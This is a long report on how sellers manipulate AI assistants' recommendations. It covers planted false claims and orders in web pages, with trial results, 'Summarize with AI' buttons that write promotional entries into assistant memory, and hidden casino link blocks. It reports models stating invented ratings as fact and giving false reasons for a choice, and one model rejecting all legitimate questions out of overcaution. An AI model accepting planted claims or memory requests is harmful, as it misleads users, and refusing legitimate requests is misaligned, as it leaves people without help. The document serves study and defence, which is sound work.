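| Where the text went | Form | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible body of the page | Claims | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Visible body of the page | Orders | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
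| Metadata | Claims | 11 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Link and image attributes | Claims | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Link and image attributes | Orders | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Orders never got Sonnet to put the business first. In the two places where the researchers tried both forms, claims succeeded in 18 of 28 trials and orders in 5 of 32.

Part of this gap comes from trials that targeted a rival. Eight of the order trials used an instruction not to recommend a particular rival, and all eight failed. Removing one rival does little for a business that isn't on the list, because the next rival moves up. Four of the claim trials also used claims against a rival, and only one succeeded. The gap remains without these 12 trials, with claims succeeding in 17 of 24 and orders in 5 of 24.

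Only two of the 23 edits succeeded in all four contexts. Both were ready-made ranked lists with the business at the top, one in the visible text and the other in the metadata. Across all placements, such lists succeeded in 20 of 28 trials and other claims in 15 of 32. The lists probably did better because the user had asked for a ranked list, and the page already contained an answer in that form. The ETH researchers had seen a simpler form of this effect in 2024, when hidden text worked better if it repeated the shopper's wording.

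Hiding a claim made it somewhat less effective, though the numbers are small. Claims in metadata or attributes, which a visitor reading the page normally would not see, succeeded in 23 of 44 trials, compared with 12 of 16 for claims in the visible body. The hidden claims could work only because Anthropic's fetch tool kept the parts of the page that contained them. Image alt text, which the extractor in Saxton's bin-collection test dropped, was present in 96 of the 110 pages that Caville and colleagues saved. None of the saved pages contained HTML comments, so the study could not test them.

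In four of the edits, the researchers converted the text to Base64, which turns words into seemingly meaningless characters. These edits succeeded in six of eight trials on Haiku and none of eight on Sonnet. A filter that searches for suspicious words would miss the encoded text unless it decoded it first.

In one trial on Sonnet, the researchers promoted a wildlife tour operator by changing only the link titles and image descriptions on its website. The attacker identified from the start that Sonnet justified its top choices with review counts and star ratings, but it began with general praise, which earned the operator only an honourable mention. On the seventh attempt, it invented ratings for the operator in the same format as its rivals' and credited them to a review platform. The operator rose to second place, and Sonnet wrote that it "markets itself as" top-rated. On the eighth attempt,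 the attacker repeated the claim across many more links, and the operator dropped off the list. On the ninth, the attacker went back to fewer links, and Sonnet ranked the operator first and stated the invented figures as fact.

### Why a model may refuse an order and accept a claim

Commands don't belong in a web page, so a model can learn to ignore them without knowing anything about restaurants or tours. Sonnet sometimes ignored them, describing the text as an embedded instruction and naming the page it came from.

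A false claim has no such giveaway, because the assistant visits pages to collect claims. Rejecting the tour operator's invented rating would have required evidence that it was false, but Sonnet had only a set of web pages, one of which presented the rating as true. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) likewise note that a factual premise gives models trained to reject injected instructions "no instruction to reject".

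Louck and colleagues studied AI agents that shop and pay for people through AP2, a payment protocol. Adding a single claim about stock, or about how one product related to another, could make an agent buy a more expensive item than it otherwise would have. This worked in 73.3% of trials on one of Google's inexpensive Flash-Lite models. It also worked to some extent on all 17 Google models they tested, including some on which commands failed. But on the Flash-Lite models, a command to fetch another user's payment details succeeded 90% of the time.

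*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares hidden orders with hidden false facts more directly. The researchers used a framework called SearchGEO to ask 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and added attack pages to saved search results. In one part of the test, they put either an order or a false fact in the same hidden parts of a page. On average, the models recommended the chosen product or service in 0.3% of cases with the orders and 2.4% with the false facts. Most models resisted both, and more than half of the gap came from Gemini 3 Flash, where the rates were 2.3% and 18.2%.

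Haiku 4.5, one of them, accepted none of the hidden claims in SearchGEO, although hidden claims moved businesses to first place in most of the SIREN trials on the same model. SearchGEO used a fixed text for each case, whereas the SIREN attacker could revise its text up to 19 times after seeing the model's answers. In *Humanity's Last Choice*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing scores from studies that allow different kinds of editing, since a higher score may reflect more freedom to edit rather than a better method.

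To guard against false claims, Caville and colleagues suggest discounting a ranking that only one page supports, but a seller can plant the supporting pages too. When Chen and colleagues planted one, two or three different pages that agreed with each other, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the target in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases. Repeating the same page had almost no effect. A model that looks for agreement between sources would also have to check that they are independent, which is much harder than checking that they agree.

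Some models resist false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the attacker's choice in none of 264 SearchGEO attacks, often because it identified the planted pages as coordinated and answered from the others. Louck and colleagues found that another company's model was swayed only 1.2% of the time, and concluded that resistance can probably be trained.

This caution may also lead a model to reject honest sellers along with dishonest ones. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, and supplied only genuine search results. Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons. GPT-5.4-mini answered those questions well, but when the researchers planted pages about an invented add-on, it told the user to install the add-on every time. New businesses seem most likely to suffer from a model's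 caution because few other pages support their claims.

### Edits that stop a page from being found

SIREN starts after the search has finished, so the share of questions for which the assistant retrieves the page (r) is 100%. On the live web, an edit can also change r, because search systems choose pages partly by how well their text matches the query.

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this with Amazon product data. In their system, a search stage picked ten products, a reranker put them in order and passed the top five to a language model, and the model recommended three. They tested seven ways of editing a description to promote a product that originally ranked tenth. First they inserted the edited description directly into the later stages, as most earlier studies had done. Then they put it back in the catalogue and ran the whole search again.

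A standard order to the model got the product recommended in 43.5% of cases when the description was inserted directly, but in about 15% with the full search. The order was unrelated to what the shopper was looking for, so it weakened the match between the description and the query, and about 40% of the edited descriptions never got past the first stage. The success rate for text giving reasons to prefer the product rose from 49.5% to 53.5% in the full search, because the text repeated the shopper's query, which made the product easier to find. For imitation reviews, the rate fell from 55% to about 47%. Strings found by computer search, like those used on the coffee machines in 2024, had little effect in either setup.

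This suggests that live retrieval would widen the gap between claims and orders that SIREN found. A list headed with the words a tourist might search for probably helps a page rank, while an order to an AI model probably doesn't. But the loss may be smaller on real websites than in the Amazon data. One added sentence changes a short product description much more than a long restaurant guide, and search engines also rank pages by things other than the text, such as a site's reputation. Yin and colleagues also used a single small model, Qwen3-8B, for both reranking and recommendations.

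A seller can avoid much of the retrieval problem by adding text to a page that assistants already find. Forums and wikis are convenient for this because anyone can write on them and search engines retrieve their pages based on the whole site's reputation (Luo and Chen, 2026, *One Polluted Page Is Enough*). Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this attack, which they call WARP, on three open-source agents that run many searches and write a long report. For each topic, they found the user-written page that an agent retrieved most often and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. They added the words by intercepting the agents' search results, so nothing appeared on the real sites.

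Their results separate retrieval from persuasion:

| Agent | Retrieved the edited page | Named the invented product, if retrieved | Named it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the other two multiplied together. An agent that did not retrieve the page never named the product, so p₀ was again zero. Retrieval varied greatly by topic. Questions about cancelling a cable subscription repeatedly led to the same few Reddit threads, while questions about weight-loss supplements had almost no recurring page to edit. Success was also easier to achieve than in SIREN, since a mention anywhere in the report counted. The agents wrote with GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, and Zhang and colleagues did not attack the commercial research agents.

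### Groups of pages and live assistants

A seller with more resources can build several pages. Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *EcoGEO*, invented products and placed a page about each product fifth in a list of ten search results. The other nine pages were real. The agent could then search further, open pages and follow links. With one plain product page, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended the product for 41% of the questions in one dataset and 53% in another. Rewriting that page to appeal to AI models made almost no difference. Replacing it with a buying guide that linked to six supporting pages, including reviews, news and forum posts, raised the rates to 56% and 65%. The gains were larger for GPT-5.1 and Qwen 3.6.

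Most of the 65% success rate for the seller's network of pages came from being in the search results, which would not have been clear without the plain-page comparison. The network also had an advantage in later searches, because the test system always included one of the seller's pages and the network gave it more pages to choose a relevant one from.

All of these experiments used saved or altered search results. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, put their pages online. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of each product, with the same specifications and almost the same price but different descriptions and reviews. They then asked ChatGPT running GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok to rank the pages at the six addresses. Text made with Jin and colleagues' method, which revises a description until a model ranks it highly, came first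 for 66% to 76% of the brands, compared with 17% expected by chance. Persuasive visible text therefore affects assistants other than Claude, and live pages as well as saved ones. But because the researchers again supplied the addresses, the test doesn't show whether the assistants would have found the pages themselves. The order of the addresses also affected the rankings. On ChatGPT, the same text came first for 74% of brands with one order and 94% with the reverse.

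Kong and colleagues also gave the six texts directly to Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model than those in SIREN. Sonnet 5.5 put the original description first for 45% of the brands, more often than any other version, and ranked the text made with Jin and colleagues' method last on average. This is encouraging, but the researchers had tuned that text on OpenAI's models, with a final round of feedback from ChatGPT. The edits that worked on Sonnet 5 came from an attacker that could see Sonnet 5's answers, and the attacker never saw Sonnet 5.5's.

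## "Summarize with AI" buttons that write to an assistant's memory

A page edit works only if the assistant retrieves the edited page, so the seller has to get that page into the search results for every new question. An entry in the assistant's saved memory avoids this because it carries over from one conversation to the next. Planting such an entry is called memory poisoning.

In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to try to write to AI assistants' memory, a practice the researchers called AI recommendation poisoning. Their evidence of attempts is solid, but they did not measure how often the attempts succeeded. Later tests of planted memories have used documents instead of buttons.

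### One click, two requests

Most major AI assistants accept a prompt through their web address. Anyone can add encoded text to the address to make a link that opens a new chat with that text in the input box. Such links have honest uses. The forum post *It's Dead Jim?* describes using them to make ChatGPT a browser's default search engine. A website can also put such a link behind a button to give readers a summary of an article in one click.

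The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes screenshots in which Microsoft demonstrated the trick with a fictional productivity site. Hovering over the button showed a Perplexity link containing the whole prompt, an instruction to summarize the article and remember the site as the best source of productivity advice. After the click, the prompt appeared in the input box and the assistant began to answer. Its saved memories later listed the site as the user's preferred source.

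The site had called itself the best source, but the assistant saved this to memory as the user's preference, which is something assistants try to respect. The saved entry also no longer contained the instruction to remember, so a filter that looked for commands in later conversations would find only a harmless-looking preference.

Text from the button's link reaches the model as the user's own message, whereas hidden text in a web page reaches it as tool output. Even a model that never confused users with web pages would therefore have reason to obey the link's text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways AI agents come to write to long-term memory. The buttons rely on the simplest, an explicit instruction, which the agent carries out without judging whether the content is worth keeping.

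When the user starts another conversation, the assistant puts some or all of its memories into the context. Dash and colleagues found that current systems have no robust way to track where a memory came from, including whether a button created it. Memories can also shape ChatGPT's search queries, so a remembered source could appear in the results more often, as well as being treated more favourably when it does.

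### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts meant to plant a promotional memory, from 31 companies in 14 industries. Some accounts confuse these numbers. For example, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives "over 50 companies".

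A website button shows up in email traffic only if someone emails its link, so more than 31 companies probably use such buttons. Microsoft did not say how many links it reviewed or how many people clicked them, so the figures show that the practice exists in many industries, but not how common it is.

The companies worked in fields such as finance, health, law, software, marketing and recipes. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. One prompt promoted a domain easily mistaken for a well-known website.

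Microsoft published six of the prompts with the names removed. Each combines a request to summarize something with a request to remember the site, for instance as a "trusted", "authoritative" or "go-to" source on its subject. Three mention citations, and only one, for an event-planning service, comes close to recommending a product. A more aggressive type gave the assistant a paragraph of sales copy to remember, including product features. Microsoft also mentions orders to recommend a company first, but none of the published examples contains one. Most of these companies seem to have wanted the assistant to cite them, a more modest aim than being listed first among products.

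Microsoft adds that many of the sites have comment sections or forums, and that an assistant that trusts a whole site might also trust what strangers write there. Zhang and colleagues' results with forum pages make this plausible, but Microsoft gives no example.

### A growth hack with ready-made code

The method was public months before Microsoft wrote about it. Yesilyurt (2025), in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, proposed it that June as a new source of visitors for websites losing traffic from Google. Yesilyurt, a search marketer, called it CiteMET, for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable". The article contained sample links for five assistants. Each link's prompt combined a request for a summary with a description of Yesilyurt's own site as an authority on AI and search. Yesilyurt compared the method to building an email list and suggested that shops use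 it before Black Friday so that customers' assistants would already have the brand in memory when the sales began.

Software soon made the method easy to copy. Yesilyurt offered a free link generator and a plugin for WordPress, a popular system for running websites. LLMrefs, a company that tracks how often AI assistants mention brands, maintains a code package, which it advertises in *citemet* as a way to build "brand presence in AI conversation memory". A developer supplies a page address, a brand name and a template, and the package returns a link for each assistant. The sample template in Berry's *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* (2025) already includes a request to remember the brand as an expert. Microsoft blamed tools like these for the method's rapid spread, and the similar wording of the prompts it found fits that explanation.

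Berry also suggests that conversations started by the buttons could end up in training data and so teach future models about the brand. Search Engine Journal was sceptical of a similar claim by a plugin's creator, who said the buttons would build "domain authority" with chatbots. It said that systems like ChatGPT have no such thing, and that the buttons' effect on other people's answers was unclear.

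Yesilyurt's evidence that the method works is a set of screenshots, mostly of visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. Those visits may have nothing to do with memory, because the button makes an assistant summarize the page and a reader may follow the link in that summary back to the site.

### From a saved memory to a changed answer

Microsoft's report opens with an invented story about a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because an assistant with a poisoned memory recommended it. Microsoft does not report how often the real prompts got an assistant to save a memory, and it did not compare recommendations with and without the saved memory. It says only that the results varied between assistants and over time.

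The missing figures determine whether the buttons are worth anything to a company. Suppose that a share w of clicks leads to a saved memory, that each affected user later asks n questions on the subject, that the memory enters the context for a share g of those questions, and that it then raises the company's chance of a recommendation by d. Then

extra recommendations = clicks × w × n × g × d

With invented figures of 10,000 clicks, w = 40%, n = 20, g = 90% and d = 10 percentage points, the company gains 7,200 recommendations. If w is 2% and d is one percentage point, with the other figures unchanged, it gains 36.

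Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test, in *Hidden in Memory*. They planted text in documents such as news articles and legal filings, gave the documents to AI models with memory, and checked whether the models saved a false fact about the user. Then, in a new conversation without the document, they checked whether a memory manager retrieved the false fact and whether the fact affected the answer. In one example, a marketing page makes an assistant remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drink.

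The researchers compared two kinds of planted text. One was a fake user review. The other was a template that worked across many documents, which they developed by having one language model write drafts and another explain why they had failed. The table shows the results for false facts meant to influence conversation, such as preferences and beliefs, in systems where the model writes its own memories.

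| Model | Saved after a fake review | Saved after the refined text | Retrieved for a related question | Affected the answer, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 99% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 64% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 89% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 63% | 95% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 96% | 95% | 85% |

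The false fact had much less effect when the later question was unrelated to it. For unrelated questions, the memory manager retrieved the fact only 3% to 8% of the time, and even when the fact was in the context, it affected at most 6% of answers. A planted preference for a cryptocurrency site could therefore influence a conversation about savings months later, but would rarely affect one about recipes.

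When a separate memory manager chose which memories to use, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases for related questions. These are compliance rates scored by a judge model, so they may overstate the effect.

It is hard to say whether a real button would do better or worse. It might do worse because the companies' prompts are plain one-line requests that nobody refined through a long search. But a button puts the request into the user's own message, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues had to get their text from a document into memory. Dash and colleagues also excluded attackers who could write in the user's messages. A simple "remember" there may well work more often than a fake review in a document, because saved memories are meant to record what users ask the assistant to remember.

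The success of these attacks also depends on the memory software. Dash and colleagues tested several kinds of attack on two AI agents. The attacks succeeded about 50% of the time on average, and more often against agents that write and retrieve memories more readily. *MemoryDojo* (2026) compares five memory systems. Planted entries came up in over 80% of later tasks on two of them, but in only 33% on a third, Graphiti. Another, Mem0, uses a language model to extract facts from each session, which may have filtered out some of the planted text.

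Measuring the effect on real users would be harder still, because an assistant's memory differs from user to user. The programmer Simon Willison had to repeat an experiment after realising that ChatGPT had access to a location from earlier chats. An investigator who uses a new account to test a suspicious recommendation may get a normal answer, because that account lacks the planted memory.

### What readers agree to when they click

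Promoters of the buttons see them as a service. Berry describes them as "user-initiated shares" that give the reader a useful summary. Yesilyurt argues that every indexed website already feeds language models, and that the buttons only let a site influence how its content is introduced. In *CiteMET Method Part 2* (2025), Yesilyurt similarly defends notes at the end of articles that tell AI systems to cite the site, writing "This isn't spam" and likening the notes to the page descriptions that websites have long written for Google.

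Readers can also see the prompt in both the link's address and the assistant's input box, which counts in the buttons' favour and makes them a borderline case of a hidden prompt. But few readers are likely to check. On a computer, they would have to hover over the button and read a long address full of encoding symbols. They cannot hover on a phone, and Berry says that most AI use happens on mobile devices. Yesilyurt also suggests using link shorteners to track clicks, which would replace the address containing the prompt with a short one. If the assistant submits the prompt immediately, the reader sees it in the chat only when it is already running.

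Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a flaw that let a link to Claude carry instructions the user could not see in the input box. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw, and Microsoft does not report that any of the 31 companies used it.

The argument that the user chose to click is weaker. Someone who clicks "Summarize with AI" has agreed to a summary of one article. Nothing in that label suggests a lasting change to the assistant's view of the company. A company that thinks its readers would welcome the change could label the button "Summarize this and remember us as a trusted source", and a click would then show agreement to both.

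The button would also be just as useful to readers without the memory request. Yesilyurt's article gives examples for particular kinds of website, including a recipe blog whose button asks ChatGPT to adapt a dish to dietary restrictions. None of these examples includes a memory request.

*How ChatGPT memory works, reverse engineered*, from the toolmaker LLMrefs, describes ChatGPT's saved memory as deliberate, since the user asks it to store a fact or confirms one in conversation. It says this is why AI share buttons are so effective. By this account, the buttons work because the assistant treats the company's request as the user's deliberate choice.

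*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), a study of how people use Microsoft's Copilot, suggests that many would object if they knew about this practice. Participants were often wary of Copilot giving priority to advertisers' links without disclosing it. Yet on factual questions they trusted the links Copilot cited, regardless of the website. A company that gets its site cited through a planted memory would benefit from that trust and avoid the suspicion people have of advertising.

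### Adware, and how to look for it

Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that stays on a person's computer and repeatedly shows advertisements. Both persist, arrive without the user's informed consent and promote the same brands repeatedly. Schneier (2026), in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, instead sees it as a form of optimisation for language models, similar to search engine optimisation. Adware is the better comparison in one respect, because a planted memory changes one person's assistant, while search optimisation tries to change results that many people share. But adware forces advertisements onto the screen, whereas the assistant may never use a planted memory.

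A commenter on Schneier's post compared the buttons to cross-site request forgery, an attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The second site accepts the request because it comes from the visitor's account. The buttons exploit a similar weakness, since the message comes from a logged-in user's account and the assistant cannot easily tell that somebody else wrote it.

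For organisations that use its Defender security products, Microsoft published three search queries. They cover links in emails, links in Teams messages and links that employees have clicked. Each query works in the same way:

- It selects links whose domain contains the name of an assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity.
- It extracts the prompt from the address and decodes it.
- It flags the prompt if it contains "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite".

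A match does not prove that an assistant saved anything, or even that the link is suspicious. A button that asked for a summary of an article on the future of farming would also match. The queries miss some of the links in Berry's guide, because Google's AI Mode and the version of Grok inside X use the domains of Google and X, which contain none of the listed names. A security team would need to add those domains. The queries also search a week of records, or 30 days at most, but a planted memory can last much longer.

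Microsoft advises people to check where such links lead and to treat them as cautiously as programs they might download. It also recommends looking through the assistant's saved memories, deleting any unfamiliar ones and clearing the memory from time to time. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users can do this in the personalization settings.

Another suggestion is to ask the assistant to explain a doubtful recommendation and give references. This may reveal a planted memory. But a model can also give a false reason for its choice, as one did for the expensive coffee machine in Kumar and Lakkaraju's study, so checking the memory itself is safer.

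### Changes to links and memory

ChatGPT used to submit the text from a link as soon as the page opened. *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes how an attacker could use this to save an instruction to a user's ChatGPT memory with one click. Tenable reported the problem to OpenAI in April 2025, and OpenAI's first fix did not solve it. On 11 July, 12 days after Yesilyurt's article appeared, OpenAI said it had added protections that use information from the browser about where a request came from.

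Since then, users seem to have had to send the prompt themselves after clicking a ChatGPT link. *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query* (eeriemyxi, 2026), a browser add-on published that January, explains that ChatGPT fills in the text but does not submit it. Microsoft's statement that the prompts "execute automatically" was therefore probably out of date for ChatGPT by the time its report appeared. Users have a chance to read the prompt and delete the second request, although someone in a hurry may just press send.

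Microsoft says Copilot now filters known types of malicious prompt and separates the user's instructions from outside content. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported attacks. Microsoft does not give the attacks' success rates from before or after these changes.

A larger change came in June 2026. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a new memory system for ChatGPT that works in the background, combining information from many conversations into a summary of the user. Unlike the older saved memories, it doesn't depend on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something. It might give less weight to a single planted sentence, but it might also pick up a company's claim from a conversation without being asked to remember anything. Pulipaka and colleagues published their results the month before, so their figures don't show which effect is stronger.

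The new system also makes Microsoft's advice harder to follow. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the memory summary may not include everything that ChatGPT can draw on. ChatGPT may list the sources of personal information below an answer, but this list can also be incomplete. To remove a saved memory fully, users must delete both the entry and the chat where the information first appeared. On OpenAI's forum, Deltarune complains in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* that the summary makes individual items harder to see and manage. A staff member replied that the summary is not meant to replace saved memories, and some users can still switch back to the older list.

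Pulipaka and colleagues also tested defences. When they marked documents as untrusted and told the models not to form memories from them, the share of attacks that GPT-5.5 saved fell from almost 100% to about 5%. GPT-5.4 still saved about 70%. This defence could help against the buttons only if the assistant also marked text from a link as untrusted, instead of treating it as text the user had typed.

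Commenters on Schneier's post proposed a simpler solution, in which any prompt that comes from a link runs in a session that cannot change the assistant's memory. Like Saxton's safeguard, this would not depend on the model recognising a trick. ChatGPT already has temporary chats that neither create nor update memories, but users have to choose them. If links opened one by default, readers would still get their summary, and the request to remember the company would have no effect unless they later saved the chat.

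## Hidden casino links in ordinary websites

Hiding text in a web page is a much older trick than memory poisoning, which needs an assistant with a memory. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, traces white text on a white background to the early years of search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of editing sites to rank higher in search results. Casino promoters have long hidden links for search engines to find, which makes gambling an especially good example of the move from search engines to AI assistants. In December 2026, Unit 42 described hidden casino advertising that it believes is aimed at AI assistants. The old and new practices look so similar in a page's code that investigators find it hard to tell them apart.

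### How a hidden link raises a casino's ranking

Thousands of pages may match a search for online casinos, and the search engine has to put them in order. Google's original method, PageRank, treats each link to a page as a recommendation and gives more weight to links from pages that are themselves well linked. For a page A,

score(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(T)/links(T)

The sum covers every page T that links to A, links(T) is the number of links on T, N is the number of pages on the web, and d is usually 0.85. In an invented example with scores in millionths, a university page with a score of 400 and 20 links adds 0.85 × 400/20 = 17 to the score of each page it links to. A hobby page with a score of 1 and ten links adds 0.085, or 1/200 as much. Google has added many other signals since then, but links from trusted sites are still valuable enough for criminals to sell them.

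Universities don't normally link to casinos, so promoters put their links on hacked sites. *How Fraudsters Are Poisoning Search Results to Promote Phishing Sites*, an article by Sebborn for the security company Netcraft, describes a marketplace called Hacklink that sells access to thousands of these sites. A buyer picks a site, the address to promote and some keywords, and the software inserts the link. Prices often start at $1 per listing. Government domains can cost more because of their reputation, and buyers also want national domains, which help a page rank in searches from the same country. One group that sells such links to promote gambling in Turkey claims to have access to over 15,000 hacked sites, and Netcraft thinks the true number is higher.

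The keywords go into the anchor text, the clickable words of a link, which search engines use as a description of the linked page. Enough links with the same anchor text can change the title that Google displays for a page, without anyone breaking into that page. The hacked site that contains the links may also start to appear in gambling searches. Netcraft found a Taiwanese educational site in search results for Turkish gambling.

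Promoters hide the links so that the site's owner won't notice and remove them. Links hidden only by the page's styling are still visible in its source code. Cloaking is harder to discover because the server checks what is requesting the page, for example by the name the visiting software gives or the network it comes from. It sends the casino links to a search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for the engine, and a clean page to everyone else, so an owner who opens the source code in a browser won't see the links.

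The person who buys the links may be an affiliate, an outside promoter who earns money by sending visitors to a casino. Many casinos pay affiliates when a visitor signs up or deposits money. QuoIntelligence's *Affiliate Fraud at Scale* (2025) describes a network of web addresses that redirected visitors with affiliate tracking numbers attached. Many of the addresses led to one online casino, whose affiliate programme pays for visitors who become customers. Since the payment doesn't depend on where the customer came from, an affiliate has the same reason to influence AI assistants as to influence search engines.

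### Three websites and 35 casinos

Unit 42 published its notice on 8 December 2026 in a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code and files. The open-source project directory Ecosyste.ms describes the repository as a collection of indicators (technical traces of an attack) that support Unit 42's social media posts. Antipov (2026) describes the findings in *Чёрное SEO нового поколения* ("Black-hat SEO of a new generation"), written for a Russian security news site.

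The researchers found three websites with no apparent connection to gambling whose HTML contained many promotional blocks linking to casinos. The blocks promoted 35 gambling sites in 13 languages. Most targeted people in Britain and Australia, and the other languages included Finnish, Greek and Azerbaijani. One of the three sites had about 140 such blocks. Styling rules hid the blocks by moving them far off the screen or shrinking them to a single pixel.

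Text hidden in this way has a good chance of reaching a model that opens the page. Saxton's one-pixel element was still present after text extraction in the bin-collection test, and off-screen text is stored in the HTML in the same form. Hacklink's links might be less likely to reach the model, because its software inserts them with JavaScript, which some assistants' fetching tools do not run.

Like ordinary casino advertisements, the blocks promised fast payouts, mentioned promotional codes and invited the reader to visit the casino. They gave the model no orders, so a filter that looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would miss them. In the SIREN tests, claims moved businesses to first place far more often than orders did.

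Unit 42 classifies the campaign as a combination of indirect prompt injection and GEO. That is harder to establish because the hidden text contains no instructions to an AI model, which would show that it was written for one. A search spammer would also leave invisible casino advertisements full of links. The full sentences about payouts and codes are weak evidence for Unit 42's reading. A link needs only a few words of anchor text to affect a search ranking, but a spammer might add sentences to make a block of links look more natural to a search engine.

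Some of the hidden links led to the websites of a museum and a self-storage company, which fits the older explanation better. The researchers think that those pages may have been hacked too. A promoter who had put casino pages on a museum's site would want links to them, because the museum's reputation would help them rank in search results. It is less obvious why an AI assistant choosing a casino would favour a page on a museum's website. The same blocks could also serve both purposes without extra work for the promoter.

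It is also unclear who placed the links. Unit 42 has not established whether the attackers own the three sites or broke into them. Any tracking numbers in the links might show whether one affiliate was earning money from all 35 casinos or many customers had bought space from the same seller.

### A betting site that vouches for itself

In March 2026, Unit 42 had reported a gambling case with a more obvious intent. The footer of a scam site impersonating the betting platform 1win described the site as the official 1win site in India and recommended it as the only trusted source. Unit 42 classified this as an attempt to get AI assistants to recommend a phishing site and rated its severity as high.

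The footer was visible, so this is a borderline hidden prompt. The text also promoted the site it was on, whereas the December blocks promoted other sites. This makes the page easier for an assistant to retrieve, because a request for 1win's official Indian site is likely to trigger a search that finds pages with those words, including the fake one. A site about an unrelated subject has to rank for a gambling query before its hidden text can influence a gambling answer.

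The claim resembles the GitHub footnote that Nestaas and colleagues tested, which Perplexity repeated every time it read the page. As in that test, few other pages may answer a question about one brand's address in one country. But the real 1win has its own website and a reason to contradict the impostor, and the test included no equivalent. Unit 42 did not report any assistant recommending the fake site.

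A false claim of this kind can do more harm than an exaggerated one that leads a shopper to buy the second-best camera, because a gambler who reaches the wrong 1win site may give a password and a deposit to a thief.

### What changes when the target is an answer

*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes search spam from GEO by what each has to achieve. Search spam has to raise the rank of a page that people may then visit, which usually means running or hacking websites and building links between them. GEO only requires that an assistant retrieve a page containing its text. The table compares the two for hidden casino promotion.

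| | Search spam | Answer steering |
|---|---|---|
| What the promoter manipulates | The ranking of the casino's page | The text that the model uses to write its answer |
| What has to happen | The search engine counts the hidden links | The assistant retrieves the page, and its software keeps the hidden text |
| What the user sees | A list of links, with the casino higher than it should be | A recommendation in the assistant's own words |
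| What happens to rivals | They move down but usually stay on the list | They may disappear from the answer |
| Who can notice | The site's owner, rivals and the search engine | Mainly the assistant's provider, or someone who compares the page's code with its rendered view |

The shift from search results to assistants changes the user's position most. A person looking at search results knows that the casino wrote its own page and can compare it with the next result. An assistant may turn the casino's advertising into what sounds like independent advice. If it cites the page with the hidden block, a user who follows the citation finds an ordinary website with no visible mention of gambling. That should look odd, which gives the user a better clue than a shopper gets from a camera review with one invisible line.

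An assistant influenced by manipulated text can still recommend competitors, particularly when the user asks for a list. Tang and colleagues studied a Chinese network that publishes paid articles for its clients in plain view. They asked eight assistants to recommend products in 14 categories, and the answers named the network's client 52% of the time and the category's leading brand 68% of the time.

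Search Console, a free Google service that shows site owners which searches lead people to their pages, can help them spot search spam. *FBI ties SEO poisoning on hacked WordPress sites to $28 million* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the FBI has advised owners to watch it for unrelated queries. That advice followed a different crime, in which criminals used more than 1,000 hacked sites to lure lawyers searching for legal documents and then extorted ransoms. A plumber could use the same check to discover that the firm's website had begun to appear in searches for casino bonuses. The check would not show whether ChatGPT or Claude had read the site. The server's log might record an assistant's visit, but not the question that prompted it.

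Google has more to work with, and its spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. Hidden casino blocks should be among the easier cases to judge, because a reviewer can see that 140 invisible advertisements don't belong on an unrelated website without checking any casino's payout times.

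Search spam can also affect an AI assistant's answer even if the model never reads the hidden text. If hidden links raise a casino page's search ranking, the assistant is more likely to retrieve that page and read its visible advertising. Removing invisible text during extraction would not prevent this, because the links affect the ranking before the assistant opens any page.

### Casino recommendations without a hidden prompt

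Nobody has shown that the December campaign changed a chatbot's answer. Antipov notes that no one has confirmed the extent of any successful manipulation or how many gamblers it attracted. Evidence that chatbots recommend dubious casinos does not show that the campaign worked, because those recommendations have another explanation.

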